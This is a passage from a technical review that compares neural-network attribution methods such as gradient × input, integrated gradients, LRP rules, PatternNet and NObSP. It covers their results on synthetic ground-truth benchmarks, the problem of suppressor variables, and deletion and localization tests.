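Newer methods for tables try to show how a contribution changes over a variable's whole range. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, use the fact that a network's last layer is normally linear. They pass one input at a time through the network, with the other inputs at their means, and record the activations of the last hidden layer. Regression over many cases then estimates how much of the predictions these activations explain beyond what the other inputs can explain. This produces a curve $g_k$ for each input and a remainder for interactions:

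$$\hat y(x)=b+\sum_k g_k(x_k)+G_{\text{int}}(x)$$

One experiment compared NObSP with KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) and integrated gradients on simulated data. The outcome was the sum of four known curves (an absolute value, a cube, an exponential and a sine wave) plus noise, and a fifth input had no effect. On a measure where 1 means the estimated and true curves match perfectly, NObSP scored 0.989, KernelSHAP 0.966 and integrated gradients 0.922. NObSP also gave the irrelevant input the smallest average attribution score. However, the simulated data contained no interactions, which suits a method that estimates a separate curve for each input.

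Caicedo and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on nine real datasets. They set each input to its mean, measured the change in prediction, and correlated these changes with the average sizes of the scores from integrated gradients, NObSP and KernelSHAP. Integrated gradients had the highest correlation on eight datasets, and all three methods reached 1.000 on the ninth, a small set of flower measurements. On the German credit data, the correlations were 0.962 for integrated gradients, 0.764 for NObSP and 0.756 for KernelSHAP. The test somewhat favours integrated gradients, which also used the mean as its baseline. The study did not include plain derivatives or LRP.

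Choosing a suitable baseline is harder for tabular data than for images. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the single fixed baseline with the range of values found in each column, which the method gradually narrows to the value in the case being explained.

The choice of method may matter little for ranking columns over a whole dataset. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) removed the highest-ranked columns from two standard tables, Adult and Credit, and trained new models on the rest. The methods' scores ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on Adult and from 0.374 to 0.383 on Credit, where a lower score means a better ranking. Removing the top 5–10% of columns from Adult briefly raised accuracy above that of the model with every column, whether the columns were ranked by gradient × input, integrated gradients, Shapley values or the paper's own method. A retrained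 model can often recover the missing information from related columns, so this test may not separate good methods from mediocre ones.

Another problem with Harris and Grzes's experiment is that knowing the rule that produced the data does not establish which inputs the trained network uses. The missing-bias example shows that features with no role in the data can still have a role in the network. Hand-built networks avoid this problem. *XAI-Units* (2025) sets the weights of some networks by hand so that their behaviour is known, then runs the same tests on trained networks.

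Interactions have received less attention in these tests. One experiment with 135 linear, tree-based and neural classifiers added two binary columns to a table of forest-cover data. One column could preserve, remove or reverse the effect of the other. A score for effects that opposed the final one had a rank correlation of 0.987 with how often the effect reversed. The correlation was about −0.2 for both the overall size of the response and standard Shapley estimates. A single score per column can therefore miss a reversal, even when the network is small and the table has only a few dozen columns.

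## Experiments on grids and images where the right answer is known

Researchers can test attribution methods on maps and images by generating the data themselves, so that they know which cells or pixels matter. The results depend on how they define the right answer. If it is each input's contribution to the output, gradient × input and relevance propagation do fairly well on small networks, while derivatives do badly because they measure sensitivity instead. If it is whether an input carries information about the target, both sensitivity analysis and decomposition can give misleadingly high scores to inputs that only help the network remove noise.

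### Building in the true contributions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a target by adding up separate functions, one for each input:

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+\dots+C_d(x_d),\qquad C_i(0)=0$$

Every function $C_i$ is zero at zero, so input $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to an all-zeros baseline. These functions can make the target strongly non-linear, but the inputs do not interact.

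The inputs were modelled on monthly maps of sea surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the normal temperature for the season. Mamalakis and colleagues drew a million random maps of 458 grid cells, with the same correlations between cells as in real observations. Each cell's function consisted of six straight pieces, and neighbouring cells had similar functions. The sum of these functions could represent a regional climate variable that depends on ocean temperatures.

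The true contributions are a fair standard only if the network has learned the function. On 100,000 maps held back from training, the network explained just over 99% of the variation in the target, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

Even 99% does not guarantee that the network learned each cell's contribution. Suppose two neighbouring cells contribute $x_1+3x_2$ and their temperatures are almost always equal. A network that computes $2x_1+2x_2$ makes nearly the same predictions but gives the cells different contributions. Neighbouring sea temperatures are strongly correlated, so a network could get many cells' contributions wrong without losing much accuracy.

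### A dense network on maps of sea temperature

The network had six hidden layers of ReLU units, narrowing from 512 units to 16, and a single output. Its seven layers of weights put it just beyond the usual limit for a small network. For each test map, Mamalakis and colleagues computed the correlation between the scores and the true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for four methods: gradient × input, the basic rule, integrated gradients (the average derivative along the path from the baseline to the input, times the difference between them) and occlusion (the change in output when one input is set to zero). For plain derivatives it averaged almost zero, and on two example maps it was −0.08 and 0.03. Averaging the derivatives over noisy copies of each map did not help.

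As in Koenen and Wright's simulations, even perfect derivatives would have little correlation with the contributions, because reversing the sign of an anomaly reverses a linear contribution but leaves the derivative the same. The low figure for derivatives is therefore not evidence that they were wrong. Mamalakis and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity from attribution in this way. A fair test would compare the derivatives with the slopes of the known functions, much as Higgs and colleagues did with the Lorenz equations.

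The correlation of 0.8 may understate how accurately integrated gradients and occlusion describe the network itself. For any sum of separate functions, one per cell, both methods recover the contributions exactly when measured from zero. For example, suppose a cell's function has a slope of 1 up to an anomaly of 1 and a slope of 3 beyond it. At an anomaly of 2, the true contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope by the input, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, and occlusion also gives 4, but gradient × input gives 3 × 2 = 6. If the network had learned every cell's function, integrated gradients and occlusion would both have had a correlation of 1. Their shortfall therefore probably comes from the network, which may have learned part of one cell's effect as the effect of correlated cells, as described above.

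The positive-only rule did worse. Its scores all have the sign of the output, so Mamalakis and colleagues compared them with the absolute sizes of the true contributions and found a correlation of 0.58 on one example map. The rule gave the whole Atlantic positive scores on that map, although the region had lowered the output. When they applied the same rule to a linear model, it highlighted only inputs that had raised the output.

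Hidden layers can produce this difference. Take a network that computes $x_1-x_2$ with two hidden units:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2),\qquad f=A-B$$

At (3, 1), A is 4, B is 2 and the output is 2. The true contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and −1. The positive-only rule ignores B and assigns the whole output to A, then splits it into 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. So $x_2$ gets a positive score for its part in A even though it lowered the output overall. In a linear model, each input has only one path to the output, so the rule gives $x_2$ zero.

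### A convolutional network on circles and squares

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used a small convolutional network with three convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and three dense layers. Its inputs were 65 × 65 images containing circular and square frames of random sizes in random positions. Frame pixels had the value 1 and all others 0. The task was to classify each image by which shape covered more pixels, and the network classified more than 99% of the test images correctly.

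Relative to a blank image, every pixel in a square counts equally for the class "squares", every pixel in a circle counts equally against it, and the empty pixels count for nothing. A good explanation therefore needs both signs. The correlations with this pattern in the example images differed from those for the dense network:

| Method | Dense network, sea temperatures | Convolutional network, shapes |
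|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, basic rule | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | About 0.8 | Not tested |
| Composite rule | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.58 on one map, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |

Mamalakis and colleagues found the same order over many images, with the composite rule first and the positive-only rule last. The composite rule used the basic rule in the dense layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional ones. The dense layers in this network compare the circles with the squares, so the rule used there must keep negative contributions. Once a circle has received negative relevance, the positive-only rule keeps the sign and spreads the relevance smoothly over the circle's pixels.

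When Mamalakis and colleagues used the positive-only rule in every layer, the maps did not show that squares and circles had opposite effects. In an image where the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180, all the shapes received positive scores for "squares", including the circle. For the class that the network had rejected in another image, all the shapes received negative scores because the logit was negative.

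The result favours relevance propagation over gradient × input for small convolutional networks. It is less informative about networks that take tables as inputs, because the composite rule reduces to the basic rule in a purely dense network.

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute some of the noise in the gradient-based maps to shattered gradients. Depth cannot fully explain the drop from 0.8, because the convolutional network had one fewer layer of weights than the dense one. The data and the right answers had also changed. A network can recognise a square from its corners and edges, but the benchmark's right answer gives every pixel in the shape the same score, so part of the composite rule's lead may come from its smoothness.

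Depth probably mattered more in a second experiment. A network with eight convolutional and two dense layers counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather. The maps from derivatives, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the basic rule were too noisy to interpret, but the composite rule highlighted wind patterns associated with the atmospheric rivers. The true contributions were unknown, so its maps couldn't be checked against them, and the network was right only 62% of the time.

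The shape benchmark also showed how much it matters which pixel value is zero. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the predictions the same. The frame pixels were now 0 and the empty pixels −1. Gradient × input, the basic rule and the composite rule gave the bodies of the frames a score of zero and highlighted little more than their outlines. Integrated gradients did the same because its baseline was still all zeros, which now represented an image filled with frame pixels. A version of the composite rule that divides relevance equally in the lowest layer was unaffected, though its correlation with the right answer in the original images was lower, at about 0.7.

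### Inputs that only remove noise

A more serious objection applies even when an attribution method describes the network's arithmetic perfectly. Take the two sensors from the earlier example of a linear model, with a signal $z$ and interference $\eta$:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

If the target is $z$, the best linear model is $x_1-x_2$. The second reading, $x_2$, is unrelated to the target and useless alone. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

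Sensitivity analysis gives both readings the same score, because both squared derivatives are 1. Gradient × input, the basic rule, integrated gradients and occlusion (the last two with a zero baseline) all give $z+\eta$ to the first reading and $-\eta$ to the second. In the earlier example, with a signal of 1 and interference of 10, these scores were 11 and −10. If the interference changes to −10, they become −9 and 10, although the signal and the prediction are still 1. The interference cancels in the prediction but not in the individual scores. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, attribute the noisy look of the basic rule's heatmaps to this remaining interference.

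Using the average case as the baseline does not help, because the interference in a particular case usually differs from the average. The problem occurs even in a network with a single layer of weights and no hidden layers.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case in which the two noises are only partly correlated. The target is 1 or −1. The first input is the target plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and the second is noise with standard deviation $s_2$. If the correlation between the noises is $c$, the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

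$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c=0.8$, $s_1=3$ and $s_2=1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative input's. Its squared derivative is nearly six times as large, so sensitivity analysis ranks it first. The contributions are closer in size, with typical (root-mean-square) values, in units of $w_1$, of about 3.2 for the informative input and 2.4 for the suppressor. In this two-input problem, the suppressor's typical contribution is always smaller than the informative input's, whereas its derivative depends on the units of measurement. Contributions therefore work better here, but the suppressor still gets a large score.

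Most of the other methods in the analysis, including Shapley values based on average predictions, also gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The paper's formula for integrated gradients is wrong because it contains squared inputs, which a linear model cannot produce. The correct score is the weight times the input's distance from the baseline, which is also non-zero in general, so the conclusion still holds.

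*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, updated April 2026) describes how age could act as a suppressor when a model predicts a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, the model can predict the disease better by correcting for age. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

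Brain recordings present a similar problem. An electrode near the eyes picks up blinks, which also contaminate the electrodes further back. A network can use that electrode's signal to subtract the blinks from the others. A heatmap that highlights the front of the head would then be easy to mistake for evidence of brain activity there.

### Benchmarks that count suppressors as errors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built such interference into 8 × 8 images. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left, but no pixel in the right half carried information about the class by itself.

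The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. For the neural network methods, the classifier was a network with a single layer of weights. This network was almost always right when the signal was strongest. They then measured how well the absolute scores separated the signal pixels from the others. In single images, plain derivatives did better than both versions of relevance propagation they tried, the basic rule and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. When they averaged the scores over many images, the relevance propagation scores were about as large in the upper right corner as in the upper left.

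The two families therefore rank in the opposite order from the two-input calculation. Multiplying by the pixel values adds each image's noise to the scores, which makes the signal pixels harder to pick out. Koenen and Wright found a similar advantage for derivatives in separating relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the 8 × 8 study, also helped to develop LRP, so rivalry between methods is unlikely to explain LRP's poor results.

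Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. Their 64 × 64 images contained a T-shaped or L-shaped block on a noisy background. They compared three small models: a linear one, a network with four dense layers, and one with four convolutional layers and a dense output layer. The four problems were:

- *Linear.* The network had to tell a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner.
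- *Multiplicative.* The shapes were in the same places but changed the strength of the background noise there.
- *Moving.* The T or L could appear anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- *Combination.* Every image contained both shapes. The class depended on whether both were bright or both dark, or one was bright and the other dark.

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a background pixel beside a shape can help the network estimate and remove the noise within the shape. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes relative to the background so that each suitable model averaged at least 80% accuracy after training, then tested sixteen attribution methods. One measure was the share of the total absolute score that fell on the shapes' pixels.

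No method was best throughout. Smoothed backgrounds made the explanations worse in most cases, as one would expect if the methods highlight suppressors. On the moving and combination problems with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network did better than nearly every attribution method. *EXACT* (2024), a testing platform that reuses these images, also found that suppressors lower the quality of explanations.

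The network's architecture also affected the explanations. On the linear problem, the three models' explanations were similar in quality. The convolutional network did best when the shapes moved, and the dense network did relatively better on the non-linear problems with fixed shapes. Networks with almost the same accuracy could therefore produce heatmaps of very different quality. The moving shapes also had to be much more conspicuous for the networks to reach 80% accuracy, so the convolutional network's good result with them may not hold for fainter objects.

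In these benchmarks, as in the simulated tables of Harris and Grzes, the right answer comes from the data. A network that relied on only half of a shape would still be accurate, and a correct explanation of it would highlight only that half. Clark and colleagues chose measures that penalise such omissions lightly or not at all and mainly count scores outside the shapes as errors. But if the network uses a background pixel to remove noise, these measures also count a correct score for that pixel as an error.

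Haufe and colleagues require that a method give an input a significant score only if the input is statistically associated with the target. In the combination problem, the T and the L are each bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. A method that highlighted the shapes would therefore fail this requirement, even though the two shapes together determine the class. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting pixels that are related to the class by construction. That works for simulated data, but users seldom know how real data were generated.

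A 2026 study by Clark and others in the same research group compared images in which a feature was informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. According to Haufe and colleagues, attribution methods mostly highlighted certain conspicuous features in all three cases. Another benchmark from the group adds artificial lesions to real brain scans, so researchers know where the evidence of disease is. Nearly all the benchmarks that treat suppressors as errors come from this group, and tests by others would make the findings more convincing.

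### PatternNet and its successors

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a method for explaining neural networks should first work on a linear model. Their remedy is to learn from the training data which part of the input is signal. For a linear unit with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and output $y$, they estimate the direction of the signal from the covariance between each input and the output:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{w^{\top}\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}$$

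In the two-sensor example, the model's output is the signal, which varies with the first reading but not the second, so $a=(1,0)$. PatternNet carries these values backward through the network in place of the weights, which shows where the signal is. PatternAttribution carries the products of $w$ and $a$, which divide the output among the inputs. When the signal is 1, it assigns 1 to the first sensor and 0 to the second, instead of 11 and −10. For ReLU units, the method uses training cases in which the unit is on.

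The two methods did best on single images in the linear 8 × 8 benchmark. However, the heatmap for one image closely matched the average heatmap and looked little like the image itself. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate the result. A user would learn little from such a map about why one prediction differs from another.

In *XAI-TRIS*, both methods did well on the linear problem but worse on most of the others, especially when the shapes moved. They were the best methods on the combination problem, and Clark and colleagues think their tendency to reproduce both shapes helped. On the circles and squares, PatternAttribution had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true contributions, lower than gradient × input, and often failed to separate positive from negative contributions.

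Two methods from 2025, PatternLocal and PatternGAM, extend the same idea to non-linear models. Haufe and colleagues report that the methods improved on earlier results in benchmarks with non-linear data and reject suppressors under well-defined conditions. PatternGAM is designed for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, not for neural networks in general.

### Whether the network uses the suppressor

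One reply to the objection is that the network does use the second sensor. If that sensor fails and returns zero, the prediction changes from $z$ to $z+\eta$. An explanation that gave it no credit would mislead an engineer deciding which sensors to maintain. Wilming and colleagues accept that such information can be useful for studying or debugging a model.

One reply is that the two readings do not vary independently in the data. If the interference gets stronger, both readings rise by the same amount and the prediction stays the same. Changing only the second reading creates a combination that the working system never produces, and both the derivative and the contribution describe this artificial change. The change is relevant if the user is worried about a faulty sensor, but not if the user is worried about stronger interference.

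The distinction also matters when someone checks a model for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using a link between the attribute and job performance, or it might be correcting another measurement that is biased by sex. Either case can produce a high score or a large derivative. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know how the attribute relates to the other inputs and to the target.

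The objection therefore limits what a user can infer from either sensitivity analysis or decomposition, but gives no general reason to prefer one to the other. For a small network, Wilming and colleagues suggest a simple precaution of keeping only the inputs that have a high score and also show a statistical association with the target. This would remove the second sensor, but also the T and the L from the combination problem. An input with a high score and no association of its own may be a suppressor or one half of an interaction. The user can tell which only by knowing how the data came about, for example that the second sensor is mounted where it can pick up only interference.

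## Tests that delete inputs or check where the scores fall

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right attribution scores, so researchers use indirect tests. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring inputs and records how far the output falls. A localization test measures how much of the score lands on the labelled object in an image. Relevance propagation has usually done better than plain derivatives on both tests, partly because of how the tests are designed.

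### Removing the highest-scoring inputs first

Montavon and colleagues describe the deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping, as a loop:

1. Record the network's output for the current input.
2. Find the feature with the highest score among those that remain.
3. Remove it, for example by turning a pixel black.
4. Repeat until no features are left, then measure the area under the curve of recorded outputs.

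A small area means the output fell quickly, so the method had found features that mattered. Researchers usually average the result over many examples.

The pump network shows how much depends on the replacement value. Gradient × input ranks temperature first, and sensitivity analysis ranks vibration first. The table gives the logit before any removal, after one and after both:

| Replacement for temperature and vibration | Temperature removed first | Vibration removed first |
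|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 8, −1, 0 | 8, 4, 0 |
| 2.8 and 0.2 (a typical healthy pump) | 8, 7.6, 4.4 | 8, 4.8, 4.4 |

A deletion test favours methods that share its baseline. When zeros replace the deleted inputs, the logit falls faster if temperature is deleted first, so gradient × input does better. When the readings of a healthy pump replace them, sensitivity analysis, which ranks vibration first, does better. This second result is not evidence against contribution methods in general, because one that used the healthy pump as its baseline would also rank vibration first, with a score of 3.2 against 0.4 for temperature.

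Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Temperature contributes 6 to the pump's logit, but setting it to zero lowers the logit by 9. The extra 3 comes from hidden unit B, which is off at the actual readings but switches on when a pump vibrates at a temperature of zero. If no such pump exists, the extra drop reveals little about how the network treats real pumps.

Ancona and colleagues say the difficulty arises because a feature can't be left out without retraining the network. Any replacement value is also a possible real value, so the network processes a missing feature set to zero just as it would a real zero. An alternative is to fill the gap in an image with plausible pixels estimated from the surrounding ones, but Ancona and colleagues consider this extremely slow and only marginally better. Rao and colleagues add that a blanked-out patch can still influence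 the network through its shape and position, as when a wheel is replaced by a black disc. Montavon and colleagues recommend keeping the altered images as realistic as possible.

### Photographs, digits and film reviews

The best-known comparison, mentioned in the first section, favoured LRP over sensitivity analysis on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis highlighted the empty street. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* acknowledges that this was not simply a mistake, because painting something like a motorbike there would have raised the score for "scooter". But a deletion test only removes evidence, so it doesn't measure how well a method finds places where new evidence would matter.

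Montavon and colleagues illustrated the test on a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, blackening one 4 × 4 patch of the image at a time. The network's score fell faster with LRP, using the positive-only rule and its relatives, than with sensitivity analysis or gradient × input. They showed this result for a single case.

Deleting pixels by blackening them favors methods that score only the ink when the images are digits on a black background. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 20 contain ink. A method that scores only ink will have removed all of it after 20 steps, whatever the order. A ranking spread evenly over the image will have removed only about four ink pixels by then, because most of its steps blacken pixels that are already black. This could explain much of the gap between LRP and sensitivity analysis, but not the gap between LRP and gradient × input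 if black pixels have the value zero, since gradient × input also gives those pixels a score of zero. Ranking the pixels by brightness alone, which requires no explanation method, would be a useful control.

Ancona and colleagues coded their digits differently, with −1 for the background and 1 for ink. Setting a pixel to zero turned it grey, so deleting a background pixel also changed the image. They compared occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, with integrated gradients on a convolutional network with sigmoid units. For one image of the digit 0, deleting pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. This is probably because the pixels in the middle of the 0 matter little individually but much more together. The method that does better can therefore depend on how many pixels are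 deleted.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, deleted words instead of pixels. Their network classified sentences from film reviews into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". It had one hidden layer, which processed each sentence in both directions. Because a recurrent network applies the same layer at every word, information from the start of a long sentence passes through many steps, even though the network has few trained layers.

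The network also multiplies signals by gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The usual LRP rules cover only weighted sums, so Arras and colleagues added a rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For the weighted sums, they used the basic rule with a small stabilizer. They represented each word by 60 numbers, added up the scores of those numbers to get the word's score, and deleted a word by setting all 60 numbers to zero.

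Arras and colleagues tested 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, deleting up to five words from each. In correctly classified sentences, they first removed the words with the highest scores for the true class, expecting accuracy to fall, while in misclassified ones they started with the lowest-scoring words, expecting accuracy to rise. LRP had the strongest effect in both cases. On the misclassified sentences, sensitivity analysis did worse than deleting words at random.

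That failure happens because sensitivity analysis squares the derivatives. Suppose three words contribute 3, 0 and −2 to the true class. The word contributing −2 should be removed first, and LRP can give it the lowest score because LRP scores are signed. Squared derivatives are never negative, so the lowest sensitivity scores go to words that have hardly any effect. Over the whole test set, the words with the lowest sensitivity scores for "very positive" included "into", "that" and "a", whereas those with the lowest LRP scores included "wrong", "forgettable" and "predictable". The experiment shows that signed scores are useful, but it did not test gradient × input, which is also signed, so it does not show whether LRP itself was necessary.

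### Adding up the scores of a group

The result for the handwritten zero led Ancona and colleagues to propose a test called Sensitivity-n. Despite its name, it measures contributions. A method passes exactly if, for every group $S$ of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the whole group:

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with the features in }S\text{ set to }0)$$

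None of the methods Ancona and colleagues compared can satisfy this for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly, so the test measures how close each method comes. For each group size, they drew 100 random groups of features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. They used groups of up to roughly 80% of the features and averaged the results over about a thousand examples.

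A three-input function shows what the test can detect. Let the output be $\max(x_1,x_2)+x_3$, with inputs of 3, 1 and 2. There are only three groups of one and three groups of two, so the correlations are easy to check:

| Method | Scores | Correlation, groups of one | Correlation, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (2, 0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Gradient × input | (3, 0, 2) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
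| Shapley values | (2.5, 0.5, 2) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Occlusion is perfect for single inputs by definition. It does worse for pairs because its scores don't account for $x_2$ taking over when $x_1$ is removed. Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern in every experiment. Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, though on simple networks it stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups.

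The differences between the other methods depended on the network:

| Network | Layers of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, dense | 3, including the word table | All methods equivalent; highest possible correlation for almost every group size |
| Digits, dense | 3 | With tanh units, gradient × input was closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods were |
| Digits, convolutional | 4 | With sigmoid units, occlusion and integrated gradients favoured different pixels |
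| Inception V3, photographs | Dozens | Gradient-based methods often gave the wrong sign |

Each of the two digit-classification networks had four versions with different activation functions, and all eight versions classified between 97.9% and 99.1% of the test images correctly. The activation function affected the basic rule more than whether the layers were dense or convolutional. With ReLU, the rule matched gradient × input, as the equivalence proofs require, but with sigmoid or softplus units it failed. DeepLIFT stayed very close to integrated gradients except on a recurrent network for film reviews, where gates multiply signals.

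These results are the most direct evidence that the choice of method matters less as a network approaches linear behaviour. The number of layers only roughly indicates how linearly a network behaves. The dense networks for reviews and digits both had three layers of weights, but the methods agreed completely only on the reviews. Ancona and colleagues infer that each word in a review contributed to the output independently of its context. The recurrent network, which can take context into account, also reached 87.3% accuracy, so the task apparently required little more than weighing positive and negative words.

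The agreement also extends only to methods that measure contributions. Ancona and colleagues left out unsigned derivatives, and the example of the two investments shows that derivatives and contributions can rank inputs in opposite orders even in a linear model. Anyone with a small network can run the same test on it. If the correlation for gradient × input is close to 1 at every group size, a more elaborate contribution method would add little.

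### Measuring how much lands on the object

Localization tests delete nothing, so they need no replacement values. Rao and colleagues filled the four-photograph grids described in the section on class activation maps with photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A uniform map would put 25% of its positive score on the correct photograph.

Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over gradient × input disappears when both explain the same layer. At the input pixels, Grad-CAM typically does worse than a uniform map.

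LRP's good results at every layer depended on the choice of rules. The successful version used the basic rule in the dense layers and the positive-only rule in most of the convolutional layers. When Rao and colleagues replaced the positive-only rule with the γ rule, localization was poor for γ at 0.01 or below, especially at the input pixels, and good for γ at 0.1 or above.

They attribute this to how the rules treat signs. If the convolutional layers pass on mainly positive contributions, a region with a positive score in the final maps keeps a positive score down to the pixels. The pixel heatmap is then well placed largely because of the final layer. It also omits the negative contributions from the layers in between, although the network used them.

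The test penalizes noisy scores. Suppose that neighbouring pixels alternate between +5 and −3 in one photograph and between +4 and −4 in another. The second photograph's scores sum to zero, but the test counts only positive scores, so the first gets 5/9, or 56%. Averaging each pair of neighbours gives +1 in the first photograph and 0 in the second, so the first then gets 100%.

Rao and colleagues found that blurring heatmaps had a similar effect. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the pixels did better after heavy blurring than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also helped gradient × input on VGG19, but not on ResNet networks or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalization. Batch normalization shifts its inputs to centre them on zero, which makes the signs of individual contributions less informative. A user could try blurring on a small convolutional network, but it makes no sense for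 tabular data, because neighbouring columns need not be related.

Most of these results come from deep networks. Rao and colleagues found similar trends in a shortened network with six convolutional layers, tested on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but with its classifier this network is slightly too deep to count as small. LRP's lead over gradient × input at the pixels may be narrower in a network with two or three layers, where the derivatives are less noisy, but this experiment does not show that.

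### Composite rules

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, compared LRP rules by the share of positive relevance inside a box around the object. They used about 10,000 photographs for CaffeNet, which has eight layers of weights, and 50,000 for VGG-16, which has sixteen. Large objects make the task too easy, since a uniform map already puts 55% of its score inside the average ImageNet box. The table is restricted to objects that fill at most a quarter of the image:

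| Method | CaffeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite rule | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| Basic rule | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Uniform map | 0.100 | 0.128 |

This composite rule used the basic rule in the dense layers, the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutional layers, and an equal split of relevance at the input. Other composites had similar scores on CaffeNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that using different rules for different layers mattered more than the exact settings.

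The basic rule beat the positive-only rule on the shallower network, CaffeNet, and lost to it on the deeper one, VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's weaker result on VGG-16 to shattered gradients, and note that the rule has worked well in shallow convolutional networks and simple dense ones. However, the photographs also differed. Those for CaffeNet often showed several kinds of object, and the positive-only rule tends to highlight all of them. The ImageNet photographs used for VGG-16 had one labelled object each, so this fault lowered the rule's score less.

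### When the background is part of the answer

A localization test assumes that the network bases its decision on the labelled object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything around it with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit more, particularly when the object was small. The networks therefore relied mainly on the object, but they may still have used the rest of the photograph in some cases.

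A network can sensibly use the background. The 2016 summary of LRP reports that most of the relevance fell inside the bounding box for aeroplanes and sheep, while the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas. A table and a lamp in a room are good evidence for a chair, but a test that rewards relevance inside the box would penalize an explanation that correctly gave the table a positive score. These results come from LRP itself, so they can't settle whether LRP is right about the chairs.

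Even the grids of photographs have this problem. In one grid, two photographs showed different breeds of dog, and covering parts of one dog changed the logit for the other breed. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that many heatmaps that appear to fail their test may highlight features the network really used. Their stricter version avoids the problem by giving each photograph its own output layer, so the other photographs cannot affect the output. Gradient × input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on it, despite their noisy heatmaps. But this version checks only whether the scores fall on the right photograph, not whether they are correct within it.

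Conversely, a method can score well without reflecting what the network learned, as the edge filter did in the benchmark with T- and L-shaped blocks. On handwritten digits whose background pixels are zero, gradient × input would get a perfect localization score even in an untrained network.

### Localization and deletion can disagree

*Playing the Network Backward* ran both kinds of test on the same networks in 2026. It replaced boxes with exact outlines, since a box also gives credit for any background inside it. The researchers chose each method's settings on 50 photographs and tested them on 565 others. These are the results for ViT-B/16, a large image transformer, with the settings that gave the best localization:

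| Method | Share of score on the object | Deletion test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| Derivatives averaged over 50 noisy copies | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| New rule from the routing game | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The deletion column is based on the network's output as the first 20% of pixels are removed. Plain derivatives came last in both columns. In the deletion test, the new rule did worse than even derivatives averaged over noisy copies of the input. When the researchers chose its settings for deletion instead, its score improved to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP's.

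The new rule places its scores more precisely by concentrating relevance on the strongest routes through the network. The paper warns that this can remove evidence outside the object even if the network used it. Changing only the setting that controls this concentration lowered the share of relevance on the object from 0.723 to 0.461. Anyone who tunes such a setting for localization is partly choosing a heatmap that matches human expectations.

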